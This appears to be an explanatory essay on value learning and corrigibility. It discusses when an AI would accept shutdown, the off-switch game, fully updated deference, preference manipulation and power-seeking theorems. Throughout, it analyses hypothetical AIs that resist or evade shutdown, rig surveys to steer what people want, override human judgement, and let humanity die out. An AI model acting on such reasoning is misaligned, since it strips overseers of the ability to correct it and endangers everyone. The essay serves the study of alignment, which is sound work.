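### Living humans as a source of evidence

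A value learner also has an informational reason to keep humans alive, because they can tell it things it doesn't yet know and correct it when it is wrong. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts. When the information is free, this can never be negative:

Σ_r P(r) max_a E[U | a, r] ≥ max_a E[U | a]

On the left, the agent hears a reply r before choosing its best action, while on the right it chooses without one. The left side can't be smaller because the agent can always ignore the reply. In the reservoir example, the left side is 7 and the right side is 1, so the townspeople's answer is worth 6. If there are no townspeople to answer, the AI loses that 6, except for whatever it can recover from records they left behind.

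Dearnaley explains why the AI needs some outside evidence. If it compares its present way of ranking outcomes with a proposed improvement, whichever ranking it judges by will win, so the result is uninformative. The AI has to find out which ranking comes closer to what its creators would want if they knew more and could think better. Dearnaley regards this as a large research project that draws on psychology, economics and the other human sciences as well as engineering.

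In his twenty-first step, he points out that this research needs living people who are willing to cooperate, because they are its subjects and have some insight into how they make decisions. The AI therefore writes itself the same note in capitals again.

But step 23 weakens the case. Humans have already recorded at least exabytes of information (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Much of it is directly about what people want and how to make them happy, and almost all the rest is connected in some way to decisions people made. Humans have also reshaped much of the planet to suit themselves. An AI that had studied all this could learn that people dislike pain without having to ask them.

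Dearnaley offers the records as a starting point for the research, not as a substitute for people. His twenty-second step suggests one reason why. People make choices when they are tired, drunk, ill or upset, and their reasoning has well-documented biases, so a record of someone's choice may not show what they would endorse. A living person can look back and say the choice was a mistake. Records are also least helpful on the questions a powerful AI would most need help with, such as whether to adopt a technology nobody had imagined when the records were made.

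Some of the answers a value learner needs may not exist yet. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) draws on the American philosophers John Dewey and James Tufts, who in the 1930s distinguished two kinds of moral difficulty: knowing what is right but struggling to do it, and not knowing how to reconcile the things one values. The second calls for reflection rather than willpower. If many people face it, their values are partly unfinished, and no archive contains the conclusions they would have reached. An AI could try to simulate their reflection, but without living people it couldn't check whether the simulation was accurate.

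The informational reason alone gives an AI grounds to protect very few people. A researcher can learn a lot about eight billion people from a good sample of ten thousand, so an AI that valued humans only as evidence might keep a small population for study and let everyone else die. Dearnaley's condition that people must be willing to cooperate would make this harder, though perhaps not impossible. The informational reason also weakens as the AI learns, because there is less left to find out. The final reason applies to everyone and doesn't weaken over time, so the argument must depend mostly on it.

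The informational reason matters most when the AI has misjudged the final reason. If an AI wrongly believed that people would welcome a plan to end humanity, its current estimate of human values would give it no reason to reject the plan, and only people who were still able to object could change its mind.

### Why extinction is an absorbing state

In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. Human extinction is a set of states rather than a single state, because a world without humans would still change as the AI built things or the Sun aged. The set is absorbing because no action available to the AI leads back to a world with humans in it.

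Suppose the AI builds the reservoir, but the townspeople wanted to keep the valley. They protest, and the AI revises its estimate and drains it. Some losses are permanent, perhaps an old mill and a few years of farming, but the AI can still achieve most of what it could have achieved for the town. It has also learned something about what the town values from its mistake.

After human extinction, nobody is left to protest or to benefit from a correction. If the AI later found letters in an archive that convinced it people would have hated what it did, its estimate of human values would be more accurate, but it would have almost no way to act on them. A few human values might still apply, such as the wish that other species thrive or that great works of art survive, so its attainable utility might not be zero, but it would permanently be a small fraction of what it was. By the measure that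 Turner's work suggests, human extinction is therefore an existential catastrophe from the value learner's own standpoint.

The silence after extinction could mislead a badly designed learner, which might treat the lack of complaints as approval. Everitt and Hutter describe a principle that guards against this. On average, an agent's decision to act should not shift its beliefs about the true utility function, although what it then observes may do so. In their analogy, deciding to open the fridge is not evidence about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk is. An AI that is about to kill everyone knows that silence will follow whether or not people would have approved, so the silence can't be evidence of approval.

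Because extinction is irreversible, an AI should also treat small risks of it differently from small risks of recoverable errors. If an AI revises its goals 100 times, and each revision has an independent 1% chance of a recoverable error, it should expect about one error, which people will help it fix. If each revision instead has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the probability that humanity survives all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The risk per revision is the same, but in the second case the AI can't rely on later revisions to fix an error.

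Dearnaley's seventeenth step is about this kind of revision. An AI at or above human ability that mistakenly adopted worse goals could do enormous damage, including causing human extinction, and the failure would be irreversible. He concludes that the AI and the humans working with it should assess the risk carefully before each change. His next step describes another possible failure, in which the AI revises itself into something that no longer sees any need for improvement. It would then stop approaching what humans want, even if it harmed no one, though living humans might still notice and intervene.

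Dearnaley describes one way extinction might be reversed. He imagines an AI that wipes out humanity because it wrongly thinks of itself as a living thing with interests of its own. If it later became more intelligent, he writes, it might conceivably realise its mistake and "deextinct us". An AI with stored genomes and advanced enough biology might be able to create new human beings, so extinction would not be strictly irreversible.

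Recreating humans after extinction would still be a poor recovery. The eight billion people who died would not come back, and anything they cared about that depended on their being alive would also be lost. The new humans would learn their languages and customs from the AI that killed their predecessors, so their approval would be weak evidence of what the dead had wanted. An AI that planned to kill people now and recreate them later would also be trusting its own estimate of human values twice, once in killing them and again in recreating them, with no one to check it in between. A sensible value learner would treat restoration as a remote possibility that slightly reduces the loss, and would not rely on it.

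### If the AI is destroyed and humans survive

A value learner's own destruction is much easier to recover from than human extinction. Its goal is for human values to be realised, and its survival is only a means to that. If a fire destroys it and all its copies, the people who built it can build another and teach it what they taught the first, because they still have their values. The fire would delay progress towards the goal and lose whatever the first AI would have achieved in the meantime. For a paperclip maximiser, its own destruction is harder to recover from than human extinction, since humans who survived it would be unlikely to build another.

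This is why Dearnaley's AI accepts being shut down. It can't rule out that its goals are already faulty enough to threaten humanity, so Dearnaley thinks an emergency shutdown procedure is a reasonable precaution and that the AI should "absolutely comply" if humans try to use it.

A value learner needs only a little doubt about its own soundness to prefer shutting down. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of value if it keeps running and is sound, and 0 if it keeps running and is faulty, because it would then kill everyone. If it shuts down, humans will build a working replacement and achieve 98 after some delay. Shutting down is then the better choice whenever the chance of a fault is above 2%, and operators trying to shut it down is some evidence of a fault. The case for shutting down weakens as the AI becomes surer that it is sound, and Dearnaley acknowledges that an AI which thinks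 it has learned everything might stop deferring to people.

Recovery is not guaranteed either. Humans might lose the knowledge or factories needed to build another AI, or a less friendly AI might seize power while the value learner was gone. If an asteroid were approaching and only the value learner could deflect it, destroying the value learner would lead to human extinction, so the AI would have a strong reason to resist. It would be resisting for the people's sake, so if it could save them only by destroying itself, the same formula would favour doing so.

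### Asking before acting

An AI can have one of the two reasons to keep humans alive without the other when it wrongly believes that people would agree to their own extinction. Suppose it has a plan to replace all humans with digital minds that it expects to have wonderful lives. The plan is worth 100 if humans would endorse it and 0 if they wouldn't. The AI can ask first, but the time and effort this takes would reduce the value of the outcome by 1. If people say no, it can fall back on an ordinary plan that keeps them alive and is worth 60. It is 95% sure that they would say yes.

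| | Humans would endorse the plan (95%) | Humans would reject it (5%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan now | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Ask first | 100 − 1 = 99 | 60 − 1 = 59 | 97 |

The AI asks, because the expected value of asking is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 59 = 97, which is more than the 95 it expects from acting without asking. People tell it that they would hate the plan, and it ends up with 59. If it had acted on its confident belief, everyone would be dead and it would have ended up with 0.

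The AI asks because it gives some weight to being wrong, and because an answer could change what it does next. It doesn't need to be modest or to suspect that its 95% is a mistake. Without a fallback, asking would be worth only 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 94, and the AI would go ahead without asking. The fallback adds 0.05 × 60 = 3 to the value of asking, so the AI would give up as much as 3 in value for an answer.

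The AI can still carry out the plan after asking people about it, but once they are extinct it can never ask them. If people who hated the result could instead have it undone with a loss of 10, acting first would leave 50 in the bad case rather than 0. Its expected value would be 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = 97.5, slightly more than that of asking first. Asking first is better in the original case only because extinction leaves nobody to demand a reversal.

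The example optimistically assumes that people understand the question, answer truthfully and agree with one another, and that the AI understands the reply. It also assumes that the AI is not nearly certain of their approval, because with enough confidence even a question that takes little effort is not worth asking.

### Caution where the model is unreliable

The calculation treats 95% as a probability the AI can rely on. But the AI might have got that figure from a model of human values that works well for choosing hospitals but not for choosing the future of the species. Dearnaley argues in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* (2023) that a value learner able to do scientific research would take that possibility into account.

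His argument starts from how scientists use models. Nobody can calculate the behaviour of an ecosystem from particle physics, so researchers use separate models for nuclei, molecules, cells, animals and economies. Each works only within certain limits. A competent scientist knows roughly where those limits are and becomes cautious near them, and an AI that couldn't do the same would be poor at research.

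Dearnaley distinguishes risk, where the odds are understood, from what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where the odds themselves are doubtful. A casino can rely on the odds of roulette because it knows the wheel, but an agent that isn't sure which model applies can't rely on a model's odds in the same way. If it acts on the wrong model, its actions are partly random, and random changes usually make things worse in a world that people have already arranged to suit themselves. Dearnaley's example is throwing grenades around a city. He notes that grenades might help in a minefield by clearing some of the mines, so pessimism is not always right, but places so bad that random changes would improve them are rare.

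A value learner relies on one set of models to predict what an action will do and another to predict whether people will like the result. Dearnaley concludes that it has to stay within situations where it believes both are valid. If an action might have a seriously bad outcome and either set is doubtful, a suitably pessimistic value learner will generally reject the action. He makes exceptions for careful experiments and for gambles when everything else has failed.

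He frames the rule in terms of how bad the outcome might be, but irreversibility strengthens it. An AI that tries out a new kind of school can close it if its model of human values is wrong, but if the model is wrong about human extinction, all the damage is done by the time the AI finds out. Extinction is also about as far outside the evidence as an outcome can be, because there are no reports from people who have experienced it.

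This caution gives the AI a further reason to study people, because the better it understands them, the more it can safely do. Research into human preferences therefore helps with almost any plan it has. Dearnaley suggests that once human-level AI arrives, the speed of progress might depend less on inventing things than on surveying people about which inventions they want.

Dearnaley's post *Approximate Bayesian Reasoning* adds a statistical reason for caution. An AI that compares many plans will tend to choose one whose value it has overestimated, because overestimating a plan makes it look better than the others. With about 40 independent plans and normally distributed errors, roughly one will be overestimated by two standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of an error). With 200,000 plans, the largest overestimates will be around five standard deviations. Dearnaley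 proposes subtracting that many standard deviations from each estimate before comparing the plans that are close enough to compete.

Suppose the AI has searched through 200,000 plans, and the one replacing humanity scores 95 with a standard deviation of 10, while the ordinary plan scores 60 with a standard deviation of 1. After subtracting five standard deviations, the first scores 45 and the second 55, so the ordinary plan wins. The correction is rough, because real errors are rarely independent or normally distributed. Dearnaley also points out that whether the odds are known or doubtful makes no difference to an agent deciding whether to take a single bet. But an AI would probably find a plan to end humanity by searching through an enormous number of strange possibilities, where its errors will be largest, rather than face it as a single bet.

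He also recommends looking for cheap and safe ways to learn what people want, such as pilot studies, and delaying a final choice between similar options until more evidence arrives. Both depend on having people to study.

Dearnaley's case is weakest where it infers caution about values from scientific skill. A physicist who misjudges the limits of a theory finds out fairly quickly from experiments, but an AI may get no such warning when it misjudges the limits of its model of human values, particularly if people have gone along with its earlier choices without understanding them. Dearnaley also did not know how to build all the abilities he describes using only a neural network trained by the methods of the time, and thought it might be impossible.

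*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when pursuing an imperfect goal harder will start to do harm, and that capable agents have an incentive to get around human oversight before anyone can stop them. Because losing control would be irreversible, the paper calls for a limit on how hard general-purpose AI systems optimise. This limit would apply even when the AI was wrongly confident, whereas Dearnaley's learner would stop where it believed its models became unreliable.

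## When a value learner could still let humanity die out

A value learner asks people before replacing them with digital minds because it might be wrong about what they want. As it learns more about them, it becomes more certain. Eventually it gains nothing by asking, and from then on humans are safe only if it is right about what they want.

### When asking stops paying

In the earlier example, the AI was 95% sure that people would endorse the plan. Write p for that probability. Acting at once is worth 100p, and asking first is worth 99p + 59(1 − p), which simplifies to 59 + 40p. The two are equal when

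100p = 59 + 40p, so p = 59/60 ≈ 98.3%

Above this threshold the AI acts without asking. At 99%, acting is worth 99 and asking 98.6, so the AI accepts a 1% chance of killing everyone against their will for an average gain of 0.4.

The AI needs little evidence to get from 95% to the threshold of 59/60. These probabilities correspond to odds of 19 to 1 and 59 to 1, so the AI needs only one observation that is slightly more than three times as likely if people would welcome the plan as if they would hate it. An enthusiastic response from the first volunteers for digital life might persuade the AI, even though volunteers are the people most likely to be enthusiastic.

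More generally, if asking loses c units of value and the fallback plan is worth f, the AI asks as long as p is below 1 − c/f. If a worldwide consultation took so long that it lost 6 units, the AI would stop asking once it was 90% sure. If it lost only 0.01 units, the AI would go on asking until it was 99.98% sure. Designers can therefore keep an AI asking for longer by making questions quick and keeping any other losses from asking small.

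The example also scores an unwanted extinction at 0, which is too high. An AI with a reasonable estimate of human values would score it far lower, because people's survival is part of its goal. If the score were −10,000, the AI would keep asking until it was 99.99% sure that people wanted to die out. That is an improvement, but an AI that has misjudged whether people want to die out may have misjudged the score too.

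### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) formalises the hope that doubt will make an AI accept human control. The AI can take an action, do nothing, or let a human decide. It doesn't know how much the human would gain or lose from the action. The human does know, and will allow the action if it is a gain and switch the AI off if it is a loss.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the game with a robot assistant, Rob, who could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob lets Alice decide, there is a 60% chance that she will approve, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding the bookings she would have regretted.

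Once Rob has learned enough to narrow the range to between 10 and 60, Alice would approve every time, so he gains nothing by deferring to her. If waiting had even a slight downside, he would then book without asking.

Rob's deference also depends on Alice's judgement. If she makes the wrong decision a fraction ε of the time, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, which falls below 10 when ε exceeds about 31%. So an AI that considers people poor judges of their own interests may override them while it is still quite unsure what those interests are.

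### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes what happens when an AI expects to learn more later. Suppose it gives each of three utility functions a one-third chance of being the correct one and believes its operators know which one is. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI begins to pursue the first and sees the operators reaching for the off switch. It concludes that the first was wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each.

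A compromise between those two might achieve 50 out of a possible 100, whichever is correct. If the AI shuts down, the operators will pursue what they actually want and might achieve 70, even though they are less capable, so shutting down looks better. The AI can reach this conclusion without thinking highly of human abilities, as long as the remaining candidates are so different that no compromise between them scores well.

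But it can also evade the shutdown, study people until it knows which utility function is correct, and then pursue that function with its full ability. If this option is worth 95, the AI prefers it to shutting down. Once the AI is fully updated, meaning it has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still unsure.

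According to Arbital, an AI can't be kept deferential by making it believe it can never find out which candidate utility function is correct. The AI defers only because it believes that what people do reflects the correct function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them. If no observation could settle the question, the AI would pursue the probability-weighted average of the candidates, just like an agent with a fixed goal.

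None of this is a problem if the AI has learned the right answer, since value learning is meant to produce an AI that knows what people want and can achieve it better than they can. Dearnaley therefore does not regard fully updated deference as a serious obstacle. He wants an AI that may be faulty to obey a shutdown command, but he thinks a highly capable one with a long record of good behaviour could reasonably use some discretion when a drunk shouts at it to stop.

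*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that has correctly learned that people have a favourite colour and that it should respect this, but wrongly believes that it should fill the universe with paperclips of that colour. When people try to shut it down, they point out that if it goes ahead now, it will never be certain which colour they like best. The AI asks them, and they tell it red. They now know nothing else it needs to learn, so it no longer has a reason to keep them alive. It kills them all and makes red paperclips.

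| | The AI's estimate of human values rules out human extinction | Its estimate permits human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Still unsure | It has both reasons to protect humans | It asks, and people can object |
| Confident | It protects humans because their survival is part of its goal | It has no reason to protect humans |

The essay adds that the AI would resist shutdown in the same way if its goal were only 1% or 0.1% away from the right one. That may be so, but such an AI would not necessarily kill anyone, because the difference might concern something minor, such as the colour of park benches.

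Russell replied to the essay that the AI would let people switch it off. He argued that it starts from weak assumptions about human preferences and gradually converges on the truth. Yudkowsky maintained that the AI always does better, by its own standards, to get the information from people first and then act on it. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the utility functions the AI starts out considering include the right one. If they do, and it interprets the evidence correctly, it should no longer need correction by the time it stops deferring. If they don't, further evidence may only make it more confident in a wrong one.

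### Misreading what people do

Many value learner designs use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Researchers once had a skilled pilot fly a helicopter and used the recorded flights to work out what an AI pilot should aim for. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also known as an assistance game, a human and an AI jointly pursue a goal that only the human knows.

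*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire and their mother barricades the door. A robot with a fixed instruction would try to get past her, but one playing an assistance game would infer that she wants the children to stay home.

Other behaviour is harder to interpret. The essay's author rewrote it several times in one day, frowning and sometimes cursing the keyboard, and a naive value learner might conclude that this was what he wanted from life. On his worst days he has wished that the world did not exist. An AI that took this wish at face value would have a reason to end humanity, based on the evidence it was designed to rely on.

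Designers therefore have to give the AI a model of how often people act against their own wishes, and a mistake in that model can be fatal. Suppose people hear about the digital minds plan and protest. The AI was 95% sure they would endorse it. Its designers assumed that people who would be glad of a change still protest half the time, out of fear of the unfamiliar, while people who would truly reject it always protest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that people would endorse the plan falls only to

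(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 90%

The plan is still worth about 90, compared with 60 for the ordinary plan, so the AI goes ahead. If the designers had assumed that only 1% of people who would welcome a change protest against it, the probability would have fallen to 16% and the AI would have chosen the ordinary plan. Under the first assumption, the AI would not have asked at all, because no reply could have changed its decision.

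More protesters might not change the AI's mind. Four protests would be enough to make it back down if it treated each one as independent evidence, but if it believed that everyone shared the same irrational fear, eight billion would count for no more than one.

A value learner has a reason to obey a shutdown command if the command tells it something about which actions are good. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives formal examples in which a programmer's error in the AI's representation of possible human preferences removes that reason. Carey argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part of the system works properly.

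Russell's best reply is that a method for learning values is much easier to get right than a complete list of them. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but a programmer can write a procedure for finding it and prove that the procedure is correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but he doubted that anyone knew one, and he didn't think a wrong rule would be safe just because it was about humans. The analogy is also incomplete, because anyone can check a square root by squaring it, while the nearest equivalent for human values is to show people the result and ask whether they like it, which is possible only if people are still alive.

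### Steering what people want

An AI also affects the people it learns from, which can give it a reason to influence their answers. Everitt and Hutter point out that a learner using inverse reinforcement learning may have an incentive to tamper with its sensory input so that the evidence supports a utility function that is easier to satisfy. It could get a similar result by changing people.

Suppose the residents of a town want either to run their own affairs or to have the AI look after them, and the AI considers these equally likely. It can score 100 if they want looking after, but only 40 if they want to run their own affairs, because there is less it can do for them. Serving the wrong wish scores 0. If it surveys them honestly, its expected score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. A persuasive campaign would lower its score by 5 but make it 90% likely that the survey will favour being looked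 after. Its expected score would then be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 − 5 = 89, so the AI runs the campaign.

The rule that merely deciding to act must not shift an AI's beliefs about what is valuable would prevent this. Armstrong proposed it under the name conservation of expected ethics. For every action a and every candidate utility function U,

Σ_r P(r | a) P(U | r, a) = P(U)

where r is the evidence that the AI might receive. The campaign breaks this condition because it raises the expected probability of one candidate from 50% to 90%.

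An AI that met the condition would recognise that its own campaign had produced the answers. If the campaign were so effective that everyone asked to be looked after, the AI would learn nothing from the survey and its beliefs would stay at 50% each. Its best option would then be to look after people, which has a 50% chance of being right and is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. The honest survey is worth 70, so it is now the better choice.

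*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, calls a learning process unriggable if the AI cannot steer it in this way. The paper shows that an AI with a riggable learning process may refuse to learn, or even choose an action that is worse than another according to every utility function it is considering. It also defines a stricter property, uninfluenceability, which requires the AI to learn its goal by discovering facts about its environment.

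Everitt and Hutter show how an AI could apply such a condition without a list of forbidden tricks. Their agent predicts the reward it will see after an action in two ways, once from its knowledge of how the world works and once from its beliefs about what is valuable. It may not take actions for which the two predictions differ. For example, a chess program that fixed its sensor to always report a win would predict a reported win with near certainty, but it would give a much lower probability to the position on the board being a winning one. The analysis covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it leaves open how to choose the agent's starting beliefs robustly.

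A value learner might let humanity die out because people who want nothing are the easiest to satisfy. If it is free to influence its evidence about what people want, it might persuade them that humanity has had a good run and should end. They would then truthfully agree to this when asked, so asking them would not protect them.

### Changing values and small samples

Human values would change even if no AI set out to manipulate them. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor hold back legitimate ones. Giving up a prejudice after making new friends is presumably legitimate and giving up a belief under torture is not, but many cases in between are hard to classify.

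Dearnaley argues that a value learner's goal is partly undefined, because people's values come from both their genes and their surroundings, and a powerful AI would change those surroundings whatever it did. The argument that an agent will protect its final goal doesn't solve this problem, because the AI's goal of giving people what they value would stay the same even if those values changed. He compares the AI to someone who wants to wear the latest fashions and regularly replaces their wardrobe without changing that goal.

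He considers several ways to fix the target and finds problems with each:

- The AI could follow the values people would have if it had not influenced them. It can avoid obvious abuses such as terror and addiction, but there is no neutral way to bring up a child.
- It could follow the values people held just before superhuman AI arrived. Those people would have had little experience of the technologies that mattered later, such as copying minds into computers.
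- It could predict how human values would develop and follow the result. The prediction would have to include every discovery that AIs themselves will make, and small errors would grow until it was useless.

Genetic engineering makes the problem worse. Dearnaley expects that within a century of superhuman AI, it would be technically possible to turn a human into a fair approximation of a paperclip maximiser. Human values might drift that far, or towards indifference about whether humans survive, through many small steps that each generation approved of. A value learner that faithfully followed those values would let humanity die out because people wanted or accepted this.

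He tentatively proposes judging possible futures by standards that depend on human genes rather than culture. A good future would have a very low risk of extinction and plenty of what people instinctively like, such as happy children and kittens. He would define these instincts from roughly the present human gene pool, before anyone edits it extensively. He admits that choosing any standard is presumptuous, because it would let one generation bind all later ones.

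An AI might also learn from too few people. Dearnaley acknowledges that an AI aligned with a small group might serve that group while everyone else dies. This would come close to human extinction, and the survivors might not last. He suggests the group should at least include the people of every country with nuclear weapons, because those left out might start a war that kills everyone.

Even a fair sample can miss objections. If an AI asks 300 people chosen at random about a plan and none of them objects, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of people would object, and 1% of humanity is 80 million people. An AI that only added up preferences could also let an enthusiastic majority consent to the deaths of everyone else.

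### Records in place of people

An AI with enough records could build a model of people and query it instead of asking living people. Suppose the model's answers match theirs 99% of the time. If the AI is 95% sure that people would endorse its plan and the model predicts that they would, its confidence rises to 99.95%. This is well above 98.3%, the level at which asking people stops being worthwhile, so the AI acts without consulting them.

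The weak point is the 99% figure. The AI can test its model on records it has set aside, such as how a town voted on a reservoir. It has no records of how people felt about being replaced by digital minds, so it has to assume that a model that predicts votes on reservoirs can predict those feelings too. Even a perfect model would only give the AI information, and there would still be nobody for it to benefit.

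The AI could also store genes as a backup. Dearnaley suggests hiding probes around the solar system, each carrying a library and a collection of genes. The probes would switch on from time to time, check whether Earth was still inhabited, and repopulate it if not. He thinks this would make extinction by war temporary, but that a paperclip maximiser would turn the probes into paperclips.

A backup like this could also make a value learner less careful. If repopulating the Earth would restore 30 units of the value lost in an unwanted extinction, the AI would stop asking once it was 96.7% confident instead of 98.3%.

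### Whether a nearly right learner corrects itself

Dearnaley's general reply to all these failures is that if people can see that a fault would be disastrous, a sufficiently capable value learner should see it too and try to fix it. Anyone who worries about a particular fault therefore has to explain why the AI would not notice it or could not repair it in time. He believes the basin of attraction is fairly large, and that designers would miss it only if they made a mistake as serious as leaving the wings off an aeroplane, rather than one as small as leaving a fastener loose.

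He also accepts that the correction might come too late, and he even counts an AI as having corrected itself if it wipes out humanity and later recreates it. So even if the basin of attraction, as he defines it, is large, people may survive in only a small part of it.

An AI with too much self-interest would be outside the basin. Dearnaley grants that it could follow his reasoning, agree that its goals were faulty and keep them anyway. He thinks language models could easily pick up such self-interest from human writing.

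*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* discusses a related claim by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences, so if it has learned a distorted version of what people want, the distortion will probably persist. He expected a broad basin of attraction around corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, instead. A corrigible AI with a rough idea of its overseers' preferences would still know that they wanted that idea to become more accurate.

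Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that even this is too optimistic. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new design only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders can fix any leaks that the lake tests reveal. Once the ship passes every test, the remaining faults are ones that only the ocean would expose. To find those in advance, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

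A fault in an AI's goals may show up only after the AI has done years of research, improved itself and thought hard about those goals. Developers who see bad behaviour before then can train it away, but they may not know whether they have removed the cause or only taught the AI to pass their tests. Even an AI that wanted to help might not find a fault that would appear only in circumstances it had not yet met.

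A reader objected that the AI might notice problems as they arose and report them, much as people who lose their religion often have doubts long before they stop believing. Gillen agreed that this could sometimes work, but expected most of the changes to happen too quickly. He considers the approach almost certain to fail, though he reached that estimate by imagining faults that tests would miss, and he admits this method could exaggerate the danger.

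His essay is about corrigibility, but a value learner that tries to correct its own faults faces the same difficulty. The basin of attraction may also be much wider for some errors than for others. For example, a learner that overestimates how much people enjoy festivals will adjust when they complain, but one that mistakes complaints for irrational fear will not, because it has misunderstood the evidence that could correct it. Dearnaley proposes estimating the size of the basin by testing language models on each step of his argument. Such tests could show whether an AI understands why it should correct itself, but not whether it would actually do so.

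## What a paperclip maximiser loses if humans die or if it is destroyed

A paperclip maximiser doesn't need people to teach it values, because its goal is already complete. It can still suffer an existential catastrophe by its own measure if something permanently removes most of its attainable utility, which is the number of paperclips it can expect to make. Suppose it can expect to make 10^30 paperclips, which at a gram each would weigh about half as much as Jupiter.

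The AI loses nearly everything if someone destroys it and all its copies. The same is true if someone changes its goal, because a capable machine would survive but make something else. A rival, such as a staple maximiser, could also seize all the matter and energy within reach, which would leave the AI running but with no wire to make paperclips.

### Why the goal leads to self-protection

A paperclip maximiser would have a reason to avoid being destroyed even if nobody gave it a fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. He illustrated these with a chess robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it has a strong reason to prevent that. Omohundro predicted that, without very careful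 design, it would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) point out in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that a paperclip maximiser has an incentive to survive because it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it. If that prediction changed, the maximiser would lose this incentive. Bostrom (2012) argues more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent can place no final value on its own survival and still have an instrumental reason to survive. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* bases its argument for self-preservation on the premise that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its goals. A maximiser that met a better machine with the same goal might therefore let that machine melt it down to make paperclips.

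Omohundro and Bostrom both expect such an AI to protect its goal too, since a version with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom considers protecting the goal even more fundamental than survival for a software agent, because it can copy itself and switch bodies. It hardly matters to the maximiser which machine makes the paperclips, as long as some capable machine still has that goal.

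Self-improvement is therefore risky, because an upgrade that helps with every later decision could also contain a mistake that permanently changes the AI's goal. Omohundro expects such systems to study themselves closely before they change their own code. For the maximiser, an upgrade with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal reduces the expected number of paperclips by 10^24.

Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might delete part of its goal because storing it takes too much memory, or adopt a new goal so that others can trust its promises. Suppose the maximiser has an even chance of winning a war against a staple maximiser over enough matter for 10^30 paperclips, and the war would destroy a fifth of that matter. Fighting yields an expected 0.5 × 0.8 × 10^30 = 4 × 10^29 paperclips. If both machines can verifiably rewrite themselves to want an equal split, the paperclip maximiser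 gets 5 × 10^29, so it gets more paperclips by giving up its original goal.

The AI also has a reason to gather resources. Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter as useful for almost all goals, and a paperclip maximiser also needs matter to make paperclips. Bostrom argues that colonising space would take very few resources once an AI could build von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that make copies of themselves. One successful probe would let it gradually colonise much of the observable universe, if no other intelligent life had got there first. It would stop only when the accelerating expansion of the universe had carried the remaining matter out of reach. An agent that lacked this technology, or that started after its rivals had claimed everything, might not find colonisation worthwhile.

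Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals serve such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom urges humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means, though Bostrom does admit that he can't predict an AI's particular actions. Bostrom also avoids Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests a felt urge. People wouldn't say they have a drive to file their tax returns, for example, even though they have instrumental reasons to do it.

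### What the power-seeking theorems prove

An agent's behaviour is harder to predict when nobody knows its goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes. These model a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows the current state and each action sets the probabilities of the next one. A reward function gives each state a number, its reward. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

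Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect if its reward function is R, which corresponds to its attainable utility for one goal. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

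Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown comes from counting. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten lasting states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, each state gets the highest reward equally often, so shutdown is the best outcome in only a tenth of the shuffles. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent can reach some other lasting state, avoiding shutdown is the better choice in at least as many shuffles as accepting it is, and further alternatives can make avoiding it the better choice more often than accepting it.

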